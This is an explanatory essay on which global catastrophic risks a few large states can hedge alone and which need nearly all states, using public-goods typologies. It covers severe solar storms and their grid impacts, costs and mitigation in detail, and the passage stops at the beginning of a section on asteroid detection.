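# Which global catastrophic risks a few large states can hedge alone, and which need nearly every state to act

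## The kinds of protection and how many states each needs

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity or the collapse of basic systems in many countries. Some of these risks are natural, such as asteroid impacts, severe solar storms and natural pandemics. Others are human-made, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Scholars set different thresholds. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett's *Global Catastrophes* (2018) limits the term to risks to the whole of human civilisation. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines the "devastation" of civilisation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

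States can at least partly protect people against most of these dangers, but the number of states needed varies widely. One country with good enough rockets could deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas smallpox disappeared only once every country was rid of it. Economists call such protection a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone once somebody supplies it, and the supplier cannot exclude those who did not contribute. If most households in a town dim their outdoor lamps, the whole town gets a better view of the night sky, including any household that left its lamps on. That household is free riding, because it enjoys a public good without helping to provide it.

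Governments overcome free riding at home by taxing people and, for national defence, sometimes by conscripting them. No body has such powers over governments. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that the United Nations cannot levy taxes and a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so any arrangement for protecting the world has to give each state its own reason to keep to it. How hard that is depends a good deal on how different states' efforts combine.

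### Sum, maximum, minimum, threshold

Let q₁, …, qₙ stand for the efforts of n states and Q for the level of protection they all receive. Economists traditionally took Q to be the sum of the efforts. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules, in which Q equals the largest or the smallest effort, and later writers added a threshold rule.

- **Summation good:** Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the usual example, because a tonne saved counts the same wherever it is saved.
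- **Best-shot good:** Q = max(q₁, …, qₙ). The largest single effort sets the level. Once one laboratory has worked out how to make a vaccine, a lesser effort elsewhere adds nothing.
- **Weakest-link good:** Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). The smallest effort sets the level, as in a chain where each person answers for one link.
- **Threshold good:** Q = 1 if q₁ + … + qₙ ≥ T, and 0 otherwise. Nothing appears until the total reaches T. The economist Todd Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, gives an early-warning system for tsunamis as an example.

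In this example, five countries, A to E, make efforts of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, and the threshold is 70. The table gives the level of protection when all five act and when one of them does nothing.

| Kind | All five act | A stays out | C stays out | E stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 100 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Best shot | 40 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Weakest link | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 70 | supplied | not supplied | supplied | supplied |

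Under summation, each absence reduces total protection by the amount the absent country would have contributed, so losing A is serious and losing E is barely noticeable. Under best shot, B, C, D and E could all stay out without any effect. If A stays out, the best remaining effort is B's 25, which may be useless if the job is to deflect an asteroid and 25 is too weak a push. Under weakest link, the absence of any one country reduces protection to zero, because a disease can go on circulating there whether or not its government signed an agreement. Even when all five take part, 35 of A's 40 units are wasted because protection is only as high as the smallest contribution.

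The threshold row depends on T. When T is 70, A is the only indispensable country. When T is 35, A can meet the threshold alone. When T is 98, the project fails if even E withholds its 5 units, so the threshold good needs every country to take part, just as a weakest-link good does.

The same example suggests where help should go. If A gives five of its units to E, the sum stays at 100, the maximum drops from 40 to 35, and the minimum doubles from 5 to 10. Sandler similarly finds that income inequality between countries favours the supply of best-shot goods while equality favours weakest-link goods, and therefore recommends building up poor countries' capacity to supply weakest-link goods.

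The table assumes that each state's effort stays the same whatever the others do. In practice, when one country does more towards a summation good, others tend to do less, and if some countries raise their industries' costs by curbing pollution, part of the polluting production moves abroad. The 60 units that B, C, D and E supply without A may therefore provide less than 60 units of protection.

### Who has reason to pay

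Hirshleifer compared goods that need every country to contribute (weakest-link) and goods that need only one supplier (best-shot) with the ordinary case, where contributions add up. He found that, on incentives alone, undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A country that slackens in a weakest-link project lowers the level for everyone, itself included, by the full amount of its slackening, so it can't free-ride. In a best-shot project every effort but the largest is wasted, so each capable country has a reason to wait and see whether another will act. In the laboratory games of *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, subjects who moved one after another behaved much as the theory predicts under all of the rules tested.

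Many best-shot goods get supplied because countries are unequal. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) describes "privileged groups". Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, defines these as groups whose members would gain more from the good than it would cost them to provide it unilaterally, though strictly one such member is enough. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods formalizes this idea for a good that is either supplied in full or not at all. It ranks countries by how much they benefit, B₁ > B₂ > … > Bₙ, and calls the cost C. If B₁ > C, some country will probably supply the good, and quite possibly country 1 will do so alone. If C is greater than B₁ but less than the sum of all the benefits, no country will act alone although the world would gain, so several have to coordinate.

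Suppose the good is worth 50 to country A, 30 to B, and 20, 10 and 5 to the other three, a total of 115. If it costs 40, A pays the full cost and still gains 10, and the other four gain 65 in total without paying. If it costs 60, no country will pay for it alone, but it is worth 80 to A and B together, so they could divide the cost in a way that leaves both better off. If it costs 120, it is not worth providing.

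Barrett's example of a protection that one state had reason to develop alone is the polio vaccine. The United States stood to gain enough from the vaccine by itself, an American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research, and the whole world now uses the result. Vaccines for tropical diseases are different, because the countries that could pay for the research gain little from them. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 about 10 per cent of the world's research funds went to the diseases that make up 90 per cent of the burden on the world's poorest people. So a few rich states voluntarily supply the protection they need themselves, and people elsewhere benefit when they need the same protection.

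The *smallest sufficient group* is the fewest states whose action is enough for a protective measure to work. Among the five countries, it has one member (A) for the best-shot good, three for the threshold good, since A and B together reach only 65, and five for the weakest-link good. For a summation good, the group is undefined until someone specifies how much protection is enough.

A small group can still fail to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a subgroup that would gain even if it alone paid for the larger group's good. This subgroup has its own collective action problem, which resentment of the free riders outside it may complicate. A and B can easily disagree over how much of the 60 each pays. Hirshleifer's result also offers little reassurance about weakest links. Sandler's table calls weakest-link supply efficient if countries have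 the same tastes and income, but real countries differ in both. The weakest link may be a state too poor or too torn by war to do its part, or one with little to gain from the project.

### National hedges and mutual restraint

A *national hedge* is protection that a state gives its own people and that works whatever other states do, such as a grain reserve or a stock of vaccine. It is hardly a public good, because the state can keep outsiders away from it and nobody can free ride, so governments are often more willing to pay for it than for shared protection. Barrett explains this preference with the example of bioterrorism. A pathogen released in any country threatens all the others, so each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own precautions and cannot count on the precautions of others. Countries are therefore likely to spend less on stopping an attack and more on limiting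 the damage at home. This is sensible for each government, but it leaves people in poorer countries with neither prevention nor vaccine.

A country cannot hedge every risk on its own. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria travel with people and goods, so even a country that prescribes antibiotics perfectly will import resistant strains from countries that do not. Good public health at home slows their spread but gives only partial protection.

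*Mutual restraint* is protection that comes from states not doing something dangerous. Barrett covers it in a separate chapter of *Why cooperate?* (2007), subtitled "agreeing what states ought not to do". It is usually difficult because states face a prisoners' dilemma, which Barrett illustrates with the United States and Canada polluting the Great Lakes. Suppose each country scores 3 if both clean up and 1 if both pollute, while a country that pollutes alone scores 4 and a country that cleans up alone scores 0. Each country scores one point more by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute and score 1 when they could have scored 3.

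Two countries can avoid both polluting by agreeing that each will clean up only as long as the other does. The threat is credible because a country whose neighbour has gone back to polluting does better to pollute too (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). It also hurts the cheat, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1. With many countries the threat weakens, because the others would have to resume polluting to punish one cheat, and they would mostly harm one another. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, other countries had no threat that made sense to carry out, and they went ahead with the treaty anyway.

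The damage one unrestrained state can do depends on the type of harm. Emissions add up, so restraint over emissions follows the summation rule, and one small state's defection makes little difference. If a single reckless act is enough to cause the catastrophe, prevention follows the weakest-link rule, and the world is only as safe as its least restrained state.

### How economists have sorted the risks

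The main part of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* moves from goods that one state can supply to goods that need every state. Barrett calls them "single best efforts", "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links", which correspond to best-shot, summation and weakest-link goods. Anomaly's (2009) review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, lists the book's examples. A missile system to divert an asteroid needs one state, protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change need most of the large ones, and eradicating polio needs every country. Anomaly adds that Monaco and Montenegro could ignore climate change without consequence, but that no country could do the same with polio. The review also makes a serious criticism of Barrett's argument that weakest links give rich states a reason to help fragile ones develop, which is that he doesn't mention that each rich state would prefer another to pay. That help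 is itself a public good, and looks a lot like a summation good.

In Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, Ben Harack applies the scheme to existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival. Harack classes asteroid defence as best shot, greenhouse gases and ozone as summation, and biological weapons research as weakest link, because one country's research could endanger everyone. Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology are expected to join the weakest-link group. But Harack defines weakest-link goods as needing every member, then says that averting these technological risks takes the active participation of "every major player", which is a different requirement. If only a dozen countries can build the dangerous technology, those dozen are enough, and the rest need not take part until they acquire the means.

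Sandler's refinements deal with cases between the pure kinds. In a *weighted sum*, some countries' efforts count more than others'. Sandler's example is controlling an outbreak such as Ebola. Suppose the outbreak starts in E, and each unit of E's effort is worth six of anybody else's. The five countries' efforts then total 125 units, and E's absence lowers the total by 30, compared with 5 under plain summation. Sandler thinks such goods are less prone to undersupply, because no one else's effort is a full substitute and the countries that matter most have a reason to act. The slides also list "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the smallest or the largest effort matters most but the others still count for something.

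### How many actors can cause the harm

The number of actors able to cause a catastrophe matters as much as the number of states needed to protect against it. Bostrom's typology is useful for the first number. It starts from the present state of the world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop every small group, they have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, and human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

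A *Type-1* vulnerability, "easy nukes", arises when individuals or small groups become able to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still threaten civilisation. Five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons might not threaten civilisation, but they would if they could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Since such a group could work anywhere, a state that polices its territory badly exposes all the others, which is the most severe form of the weakest-link problem.

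In *Type-2a*, "safe first strike", only powerful actors can do the damage, and they have strong incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which each superpower could find and destroy the other's missile submarines, so that whoever struck first would survive. Protection here means restraint by a handful of states. *Type-2b*, "worse global warming", is a summation problem with no decisive actor. Huge numbers of people each do slightly damaging things for ordinary reasons like money and convenience, and the damage adds up.

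Bostrom's last class, *Type-0* or "surprising strangelets", covers technologies with a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. By definition, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated, because they misjudged the risk, so a treaty would not have helped. Better knowledge might have prevented the disaster. It is a best-shot good, because one careful team anywhere could find the flaw, provided that the others listened.

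No one causes natural hazards, so the only question is who can prevent them or reduce the harm. For man-made risks, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that those who create a risk often have the most leverage over it, but that almost any actor could in principle do something to reduce it.

### What a hedge is meant to save

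A government hedging against catastrophe may want to protect its own people, to protect everyone, or to keep enough of civilisation intact somewhere for survivors to rebuild. The same measure can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. If a food reserve carried one large country through years of failed harvests while most people elsewhere starved, it would have protected that country without preventing a global catastrophe. But if the aim is rebuilding, one surviving society may be enough, and then a national hedge is also a best-shot good for the species.

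Cotton-Barratt and colleagues split protection into three layers, which helps to keep these aims apart. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from growing to global scale, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover. Let c be the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is p = c·g·e. With c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02, p is one in a thousand, and halving c, g or e halves it. But the chance of a global catastrophe is c·g, here one in twenty, and better resilience does not change it. A refuge for the last survivors lowers p but saves almost nobody else, and how much it lowers p is disputed. The paper cites one author who favours permanently staffed underground refuges and another who thinks they would add little,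 because there are already isolated peoples, submarine crews and shelters.

### One risk, several kinds

The kind of protection depends on the protective measure. The sorting by Barrett and Harack invites phrases like "pandemics are a weakest-link problem", which wrongly apply one label to a whole risk. Infectious disease involves nearly every kind. Eradication is weakest link. The knowledge of how to make a vaccine is best shot. Containing an outbreak is, on Sandler's account, a weighted sum, and surveillance for new outbreaks is weakest link. A government's stock of doses is a national hedge, and not building a biological weapon is mutual restraint. The smallest sufficient group for this one risk therefore ranges from one state to all of them, depending on the measure.

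The same division applies to climate change, though less dramatically. Emissions cuts add up across countries, while a sea wall protects the coast behind it whether or not other countries build one. A government that thinks only of the risk, and not of each kind of protection, may decide that nothing can be done without a worldwide agreement and overlook a measure it could take alone. It may also mistake a vaccine stockpile for a solution to pandemics.

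A measure can also change kind as technology changes. Nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, largely because the fissile material is so hard to make. If anyone with a battery could build a nuclear weapon, far more people would have to hold back. The group that has to hold back grows as a dangerous technology gets cheaper. Other technologies can make cooperation easier. Barrett suggests that a climate agreement to adopt a particular technology might need no enforcement if the technology becomes more attractive as more countries use it. Once enough of them had switched, the rest would follow out of self-interest.

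## Severe solar storms

States cannot prevent a solar storm. They can only forecast it, protect their equipment and restore power afterwards. The main danger is to electricity grids. A severe storm could black out parts of several continents on the same day, and water pumping, fuel supply and hospitals all depend on electricity. A blackout of a few days would be an expensive emergency, but one lasting many months in several industrial countries could be a global catastrophe. Specialists disagree about which to expect.

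### From the Sun to the transformer

A geomagnetic storm begins with a coronal mass ejection, a burst of electrically charged gas that the Sun throws out together with a strong magnetic field. If it heads for the Earth, it arrives between about 18 hours and four days later. It squeezes the Earth's magnetic field and strengthens the electric currents that flow high above the ground. Those currents produce magnetic fields, so when they surge, the magnetic field at the surface fluctuates, which induces an electric field in the ground.

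That electric field is much stronger over resistive rock, such as that of the Appalachian Mountains, than over the sediments of a coastal plain. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the north-eastern United States in which the highest and lowest once-a-century fields both occurred in Virginia.

The voltage across a power line grows with the line's length. In an electric field of 5 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line picks up 1,000 volts. The transformers at both ends are connected to earth, which completes the circuit. If the whole loop has a resistance of 5 ohms, 200 amperes flow round it. This current changes so slowly that transformers respond to it almost as they would to direct current.

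Transformers run on alternating current, which reverses 50 or 60 times a second and magnetises the iron core first in one direction and then in the other. A steady current added to it magnetises the core more strongly in one direction, until for half of every cycle the iron can hold no more magnetism, a condition called half-cycle saturation. Magnetic flux then leaks from the core and heats the windings and nearby metal, which ages the insulation and can destroy the transformer. A saturated transformer also draws far more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields in equipment and which a grid must supply to keep its voltage up. It also distorts the waveform of the alternating current, which can make protective switches disconnect healthy equipment. If enough equipment disconnects, the voltage collapses and the grid blacks out, which can happen without any transformer burning out.

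The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, happened before there were power grids. According to *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid*, a 2013 report by the London insurance market Lloyd's, it gave telegraph operators electric shocks and stopped the telegraph across North America, Europe and parts of Asia and Australia. The best-known modern storm, on 13 March 1989, was smaller. It distorted the current on the grid of Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's power company, and tripped several of the devices that held up its voltage. The grid collapsed in about ninety seconds, leaving over six million people without power for about nine hours, and the disturbance nearly brought down neighbouring networks in the United States.

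The storm of May 2024 was the largest for over twenty years. *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm*, a review of the British experience by Horne, Angling and colleagues (2026), attributes its strength to five solar ejections that arrived in succession, none of them remarkable alone. On the index that records how far a storm depresses the Earth's magnetic field, it reached −412 nanoteslas, compared with −589 in 1989 and an estimated −750 to −1,100 in 1859. Britain's grid had no known trouble, but its operators would have struggled to detect any because they measure storm currents at only three sites, all in Scotland. The highest reading there was 14 amperes, while the modelled peak was 68 amperes, in Cornwall.

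New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, measures current at more than 80 transformers. During the storm it followed a plan for switching off certain lines, and the current peaked at 113 amperes. Without the plan, it would have reached at least 200 amperes, according to *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025). North America's grid also stayed stable and served all its customers. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) lists five equipment incidents over the three days and credits early warning with giving operators time to prepare.

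### How likely, and how expensive

Horne and colleagues rate the 2024 storm as a one-in-12.5-year event and the 1859 storm as one in 100 years. Lloyd's used old records of aurora sightings, including Arab chronicles, to estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 occurs once every 150 years, with a range of 100 to 250. *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that the British government's 2025 assessment gives a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a severe event within five years. A one-in-100 yearly chance comes to just under 5 per cent over five years, so the bottom of the official range about matches Horne and colleagues' estimate for 1859. The top is equivalent to one such storm every 18 years, which looks high for a storm on the scale of 1859, because none has equalled it in the 167 years since.

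The most detailed estimate of American losses appeared in the journal *AGU Advances* in 2026. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, the preprint by Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), describes the method. The team fitted 39 years of storm records to estimate the strongest field at each site in a given period, then ran those fields through a model of the US grid with 10,464 substations. They repeatedly drew transformer types and ages at random to estimate each substation's odds of failing. They then assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation and traced the lost production through the industries that supply one another.

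According to the published results, as reported in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, a one-in-100-year storm would cut off power to 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses and cost $1.22 billion a day. A one-in-250-year storm would cut off power to up to 5 million people and more than 135,000 businesses and cost $1.81 billion a day, of which about $980 million is direct loss. According to the preprint, the weakest substations are in Wisconsin, Minnesota and the rest of the Upper Midwest, and along the north-eastern coast. Manufacturing, finance and real estate, and education and entertainment would lose the most.

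These figures could be wrong in either direction. The model counts only transformers that overheat and leaves out voltage collapse, which happened in Quebec, so the figures may be far too low. But it also assumes that every site experiences its worst field at the same moment, which no real storm would cause, and this could make them too high. When the team checked the model against measurements from Tennessee in May 2024, the correlation ranged from 0.70 at the best site to 0.02 at the worst.

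Before this study, most accounts quoted Lloyd's 2013 figure of $0.6 to $2.6 trillion, which covers losses in the United States alone, despite the words "North American" in the report's title. Lloyd's appendix multiplies the electricity that households, shops and factories in each American state would go without by an average cost of interruption, then adds up the states. Lloyd's expected 20 to 40 million people to lose power for 16 days to two years. Other accounts describe the estimate differently. Insurance Journal, in *Lloyd's Report Highlights Solar Storm Threat as Emerging Risk* (2013), wrote of tens of millions of people losing power in North America. Oughton and colleagues' New Zealand study describes a scenario for the American East Coast, and Power Magazine gives the damage as $1.2 trillion.

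The figure is easy to mistake for a global one because two global estimates are similar. A Cambridge Judge Business School scenario (2020) puts worldwide supply-chain losses at $0.5 to $2.7 trillion, and a later Lloyd's leaflet gives a potential global loss of $2.4 trillion.

Much of the gap between Lloyd's estimate, in the trillions of dollars, and recent estimates, in the billions, comes from how long the blackout is assumed to last. At $1.81 billion a day, a three-day blackout would cost about $5 billion and a year-long one about $660 billion, which is within Lloyd's range.

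### Months or days

Lloyd's argument that blackouts could last months rests on transformers overheating. Lloyd's simulated a storm the size of 1859's and treated transformers whose internal temperature passed a critical level as likely failures. Utilities keep few spares, and Lloyd's put the wait for a new transformer at 5 to 12 months from an American maker and 6 to 16 from a foreign one. Losing ten or twenty transformers could black out a region for a long time if they all served the same big cities, and Lloyd's thought this was most likely between Washington and New York. The best real-world evidence is from South Africa, where twelve transformers had to come out of service after the storms of October 2003, at a latitude engineers had thought safe.

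Those who expect an outage of days argue that the grid would shut down before its transformers burnt out. Relays or operators would disconnect an overheating transformer, and a transformer without alternating voltage can't saturate. In Quebec, power was back in nine hours. Oughton and colleagues' New Zealand study therefore assumes a six-day emergency, with three days without power while the storm passes and up to three more to restart the grid outwards from the hydroelectric stations. The record supports them so far. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that only four storms since 1932 had significantly affected any grid. The worst effect in the United States was damage to four transformers at one power plant in 1989, with no loss of supply.

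That record contains no storm on the scale of 1859, though. Horne and colleagues cite an estimate that a one-in-100-year storm could drive up to 605 amperes through the New Zealand grid if nobody intervened, more than five times the 2024 peak. The argument for a short blackout also assumes that protective equipment works correctly, and wrongly set relays helped to cause a blackout in Sweden in 2003. A Transpower employee co-wrote the New Zealand study, and the company helped to write the scenarios, so the six-day figure partly reflects the operator's view of its own competence. The Lloyd's model leaves out voltage collapse, which would cut the heating short.

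On this evidence, power cuts in most places look likelier to last days than months, though they could last longer where several transformers serving one city fail together. Power Magazine mentions work by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, suggesting that engineers could install temporary transformers within days and run them until permanent ones arrived. If this works in practice, there is much less reason to expect a blackout lasting a year or more.

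### What a country can do alone

The most direct protection is a blocking device, a capacitor in the transformer's connection to earth that stops the storm's steady current and lets alternating current through. A country can fit these to its own transformers on its own. GAO found in 2018 that suppliers had tested them in operation but not yet deployed them widely. Lloyd's estimated that they would cost $100,000 each, or $100 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable American transformers. Oughton and colleagues' New Zealand study assumes a cost of NZ$2 million each. Canada spent $1.2 billion on the Hydro-Québec grid after 1989, much of it on blocking capacitors. Blocking the current at one transformer may divert it through another, so countries that share a grid have to plan the devices together.

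Operating procedures are cheaper. Horne and colleagues want Britain's operators to learn from New Zealand's switching plan, since the British plan only suspends maintenance and calls up extra generating capacity. Operators can also use islanding, which temporarily cuts parts of the grid off from the rest to shorten the path of the storm-induced current. Verma and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which parts of Virginia's grid to separate, and only one saved more than it cost in all twelve storms they simulated. At best it avoided $9.69 million of losses a day for about $204,000 per use, assuming a damaged transformer would take a year to replace.

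North America has a binding standard, TPL-007, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the rules for the continent's grid. Companies must work out what a defined benchmark storm would do to their part of the system and draw up a corrective plan if it would fail. They must also check for overheating in any transformer that would carry 75 amperes or more per phase in that storm. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a revision that allows one year to complete the plan, two years for fixes that need no new hardware and four for those that do. According to PolicyRisk's *FERC Extends Solar Storm Prep Data Collection for Power Grids*, the current version binds 2,055 companies and other bodies, and the paperwork costs them about $5 million a year. A country with a separate grid could adopt such a rule by itself. The United States and Canada have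 good reason to share one, because the Quebec disturbance crossed their border.

A state can hedge alone against severe solar storms by buying spare transformers beforehand, as long as they suit the sites that fail.

Warning, by contrast, is a best-shot good. Forecasters can see an ejection leave the Sun, but its effect depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside it. Only a spacecraft in its path can measure that, 15 to 30 minutes before the ejection reaches the Earth. Britain has a respected forecasting centre but no space weather satellite, so it uses American ones. The National Audit Office warns that some of these are near or past the end of their expected lives and that several are research craft whose scientific work takes priority. Lloyd's made much the same complaint in 2013. Countries that rely on one supplier are exposed to cuts in that supplier's budget.

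Britain has committed about £300 million, just over half of the funding so far, to the European Space Agency's Vigil satellite, which will also benefit other countries. Vigil is due for launch in 2031 and has a working life of five years. In 2022 the government estimated, with great uncertainty, that a severe storm would cost the country around £9 billion. If the chance of such a storm over five years is 5 to 25 per cent, the expected loss during Vigil's life is £450 million to £2.25 billion. To justify the British share on these grounds alone, the satellite would have to prevent two-thirds of the loss at the lower figure, or about an eighth at the higher. Ministers presumably counted scientific and industrial returns as well.

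### What hardening costs one country

Oughton and colleagues' New Zealand study gives the clearest cost estimates for a single country. Without any mitigation, an extreme storm that blacked out the whole country would cost NZ$1.75 to 3.58 billion in lost output, depending on the economic method. If the storm disabled only the substations most exposed in the grid model, the loss would be NZ$0.74 to 1.48 billion. The study's benefit-cost ratios, which reach 330 to 1, are based on this smaller outage and assume that the storm happens. If the storm comes once in 100 years, the expected loss from the smaller outage is NZ$7 to 15 million a year, and the ratios shrink accordingly. The table applies that frequency to the study's figures.

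| Measures in place | One-off cost (NZ$ million) | Loss avoided if the storm comes (NZ$ million) | Loss avoided per year on average (NZ$ million) | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | 0.25 | 7–14 | 0.07–0.14 | 2–4 |
| Switching and islanding | 0.5 | 90–165 | 0.9–1.7 | under 1 |
| The same with 12 blocking devices | 24.75 | 410–850 | 4.1–8.5 | 3–6 |
| The same with 34 blocking devices | 68.75 | 500–1,000 | 5–10 | 7–14 |

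Even the most expensive package pays for itself within 14 years, ignoring interest and upkeep. But the step from 12 devices to 34 takes roughly 30 to 45 years to pay off on its own, because it costs another NZ$44 million and saves only another NZ$100 to 150 million when the storm comes. The low return on switching alone is partly a result of the model, in which a substation goes out of service above a fixed 500 amperes, so a reduction that leaves the current above that limit saves nothing.

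The estimates also leave out the country's aluminium smelter. If it lost power for more than about four hours, the metal would solidify in the pots, and replacing them would cost around NZ$500 million. Avoiding that loss could by itself justify the blocking devices around the smelter.

### Why so little has happened

Not every exposed country has done this work, despite the favourable sums. This is partly because grid companies buy the blocking devices, while their customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. Slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) call this arrangement between governments, infrastructure companies and consumers a "triangle of pain". Oughton and colleagues' New Zealand study puts the equipment damage in Quebec at about $6.5 million and the whole cost of the outage at a few hundred million. (Lloyd's gives C$13.2 billion, but probably wrote billions for millions,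 since the New Zealand study gives a net cost of $13.2 million.) A company that considers only its own equipment counts a small fraction of the loss, and has that loss at most once in a working lifetime.

Regulation is meant to close that gap but does so only partly. TPL-007 makes companies study the problem and fix what the study finds, but the result depends on the benchmark storm, and NERC has resisted going further. According to RTO Insider's *TPL-007* page, NERC asked FERC to refuse a request for mandatory studies of solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, arguing that its standards were sufficient. In Britain, the National Audit Office found that the government had set no target for resilience and that the department in charge had struggled to get senior officials to attend meetings. Nobody in Britain has yet worked out how much storm current the grid's transformers can withstand.

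Some of the loss falls outside the country. Verma and colleagues report that in an earlier model of American blackouts, on average more than half the worldwide loss arose outside the blackout zone, as factories elsewhere went without parts and customers. A government that counts only its own people's losses will spend less on protection than would be best for the world.

### If only the large powers protect themselves

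If the United States, the European Union and China hardened their grids and the rest of the world did not, those three would keep their power, but they would protect no other countries except neighbours on the same grid. Unprotected countries at high magnetic latitudes, such as New Zealand, would be hit hardest. An extreme storm also extends dangerous currents towards the equator, though at lower strength, so places that have never had trouble could be affected. Unprotected countries would still receive warnings from American satellites, but grid operators without a switching plan could do little with them.

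Even with hardened grids, the three powers would lose trade during a blackout elsewhere, however long it lasted. Verma and colleagues describe a model of 187 countries by Schulte in den Bäumen and others (2014), in which the worst-hit regions lose a tenth of their electricity and take a year to replace their transformers. The world loses $2.4 to $3.4 trillion, about half of it in countries outside the storm zone. Oughton and colleagues doubt that recovery would take a year, and the loss falls steeply if recovery is faster.

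In May 2024 a solar storm heated and swelled the upper atmosphere, which dragged thousands of satellites downwards, and the number manoeuvring rose from about 300 to almost 5,000 in a day. Most were Starlink craft, which corrected their orbits automatically without knowing where other satellites were, using satellite navigation that the storm was also disturbing. Horne and colleagues fear that in a worse storm one collision could scatter debris that causes others, until low orbits become unusable. No state can hedge against that alone, because debris from one operator's satellite threatens all the rest. For now, though, a small group would be enough to hedge against it, because a handful of companies and governments own most satellites. Solar particles can also damage satellites. In a model presented through UCAR (2026), an American consortium for atmospheric research, the expected damage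 from a particle storm is about $5.9 billion, to a fleet worth $312 billion, and economic losses range from $120 million to $1.66 billion a day depending on how many satellites fail.

Hardening by the large states would help other countries replace transformers after a storm. Factories in a few countries make the largest transformers, and the United States imports most of those it uses. If the grids of North America, Europe and East Asia all lost transformers in the same week, their utilities would all order replacements at once, and some of the factories would have no power. The figures of 5 to 16 months for waiting times are more than ten years old and describe ordinary trade. A large state that had protected its grid would keep its factories running and need few replacements, which would leave more for other countries, though its government might hold back exports until it felt safe.

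A few intact industrial powers could therefore rebuild the rest, given time, and that would be enough for civilisation to recover. But they would probably be too slow to keep people alive in the blacked-out countries, because water and sewage pumps stop long before a transformer weighing hundreds of tonnes can cross an ocean. Generators, fuel and temporary transformers would have to come first, from existing stocks.

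Help before the storm would achieve more than help afterwards. New Zealand's switching plan took seven engineers about four weeks, on top of years of measurement and modelling with the University of Otago. Oughton and colleagues designed their American model so that other countries could enter their own geology, grid and economic data, and they suggest random sampling where data are missing. A few states could pay for that work in every exposed country for much less than the price of the transformers it might save, though each grid operator would still have to carry out the plan during the storm.

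## Asteroid impact

A single state might be able to stop an asteroid, so economists use asteroid defence as a standard example of a best-shot good, one whose provision depends on the most capable provider. The label fits asteroids large enough to harm every country. It fits less well for smaller ones, which strike far more often, because a deflection that only partly succeeds can move the impact from one country to another.

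An asteroid a kilometre or more across could darken and cool the planet much as a nuclear war might, the law professor David Koplow writes in *Planetary Defense* (2024). One wider than about 140 metres could devastate thousands of square kilometres. In 1908 an object perhaps 50 metres wide exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened 80 million trees. In 2013 an object about 18 metres wide that nobody had detected exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured 1,500 people.

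Nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster rather than a regional one. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, argues that there may be no sharp threshold and that policy should treat anything over 100 metres as a possible global threat. Baum also proposes a one-metre limit, because a nuclear-armed state might mistake an exploding asteroid for an attack. Objects of that size produce fireballs three or four times a month, so the only practical protection is for those states to be able to tell a fireball from a missile.

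### Finding them

Astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times and look for points of light that move against the stars. They calculate an orbit from the positions, and each new observation makes it more precise. By early 2024 they had found 854 near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, Koplow reports, and suspected that dozens more existed. Asteroids of that size could ruin civilisation, and the search for them is nearly complete. Those over 140 metres could ruin a country, and astronomers had found only about 43 per cent of an estimated 25,000.

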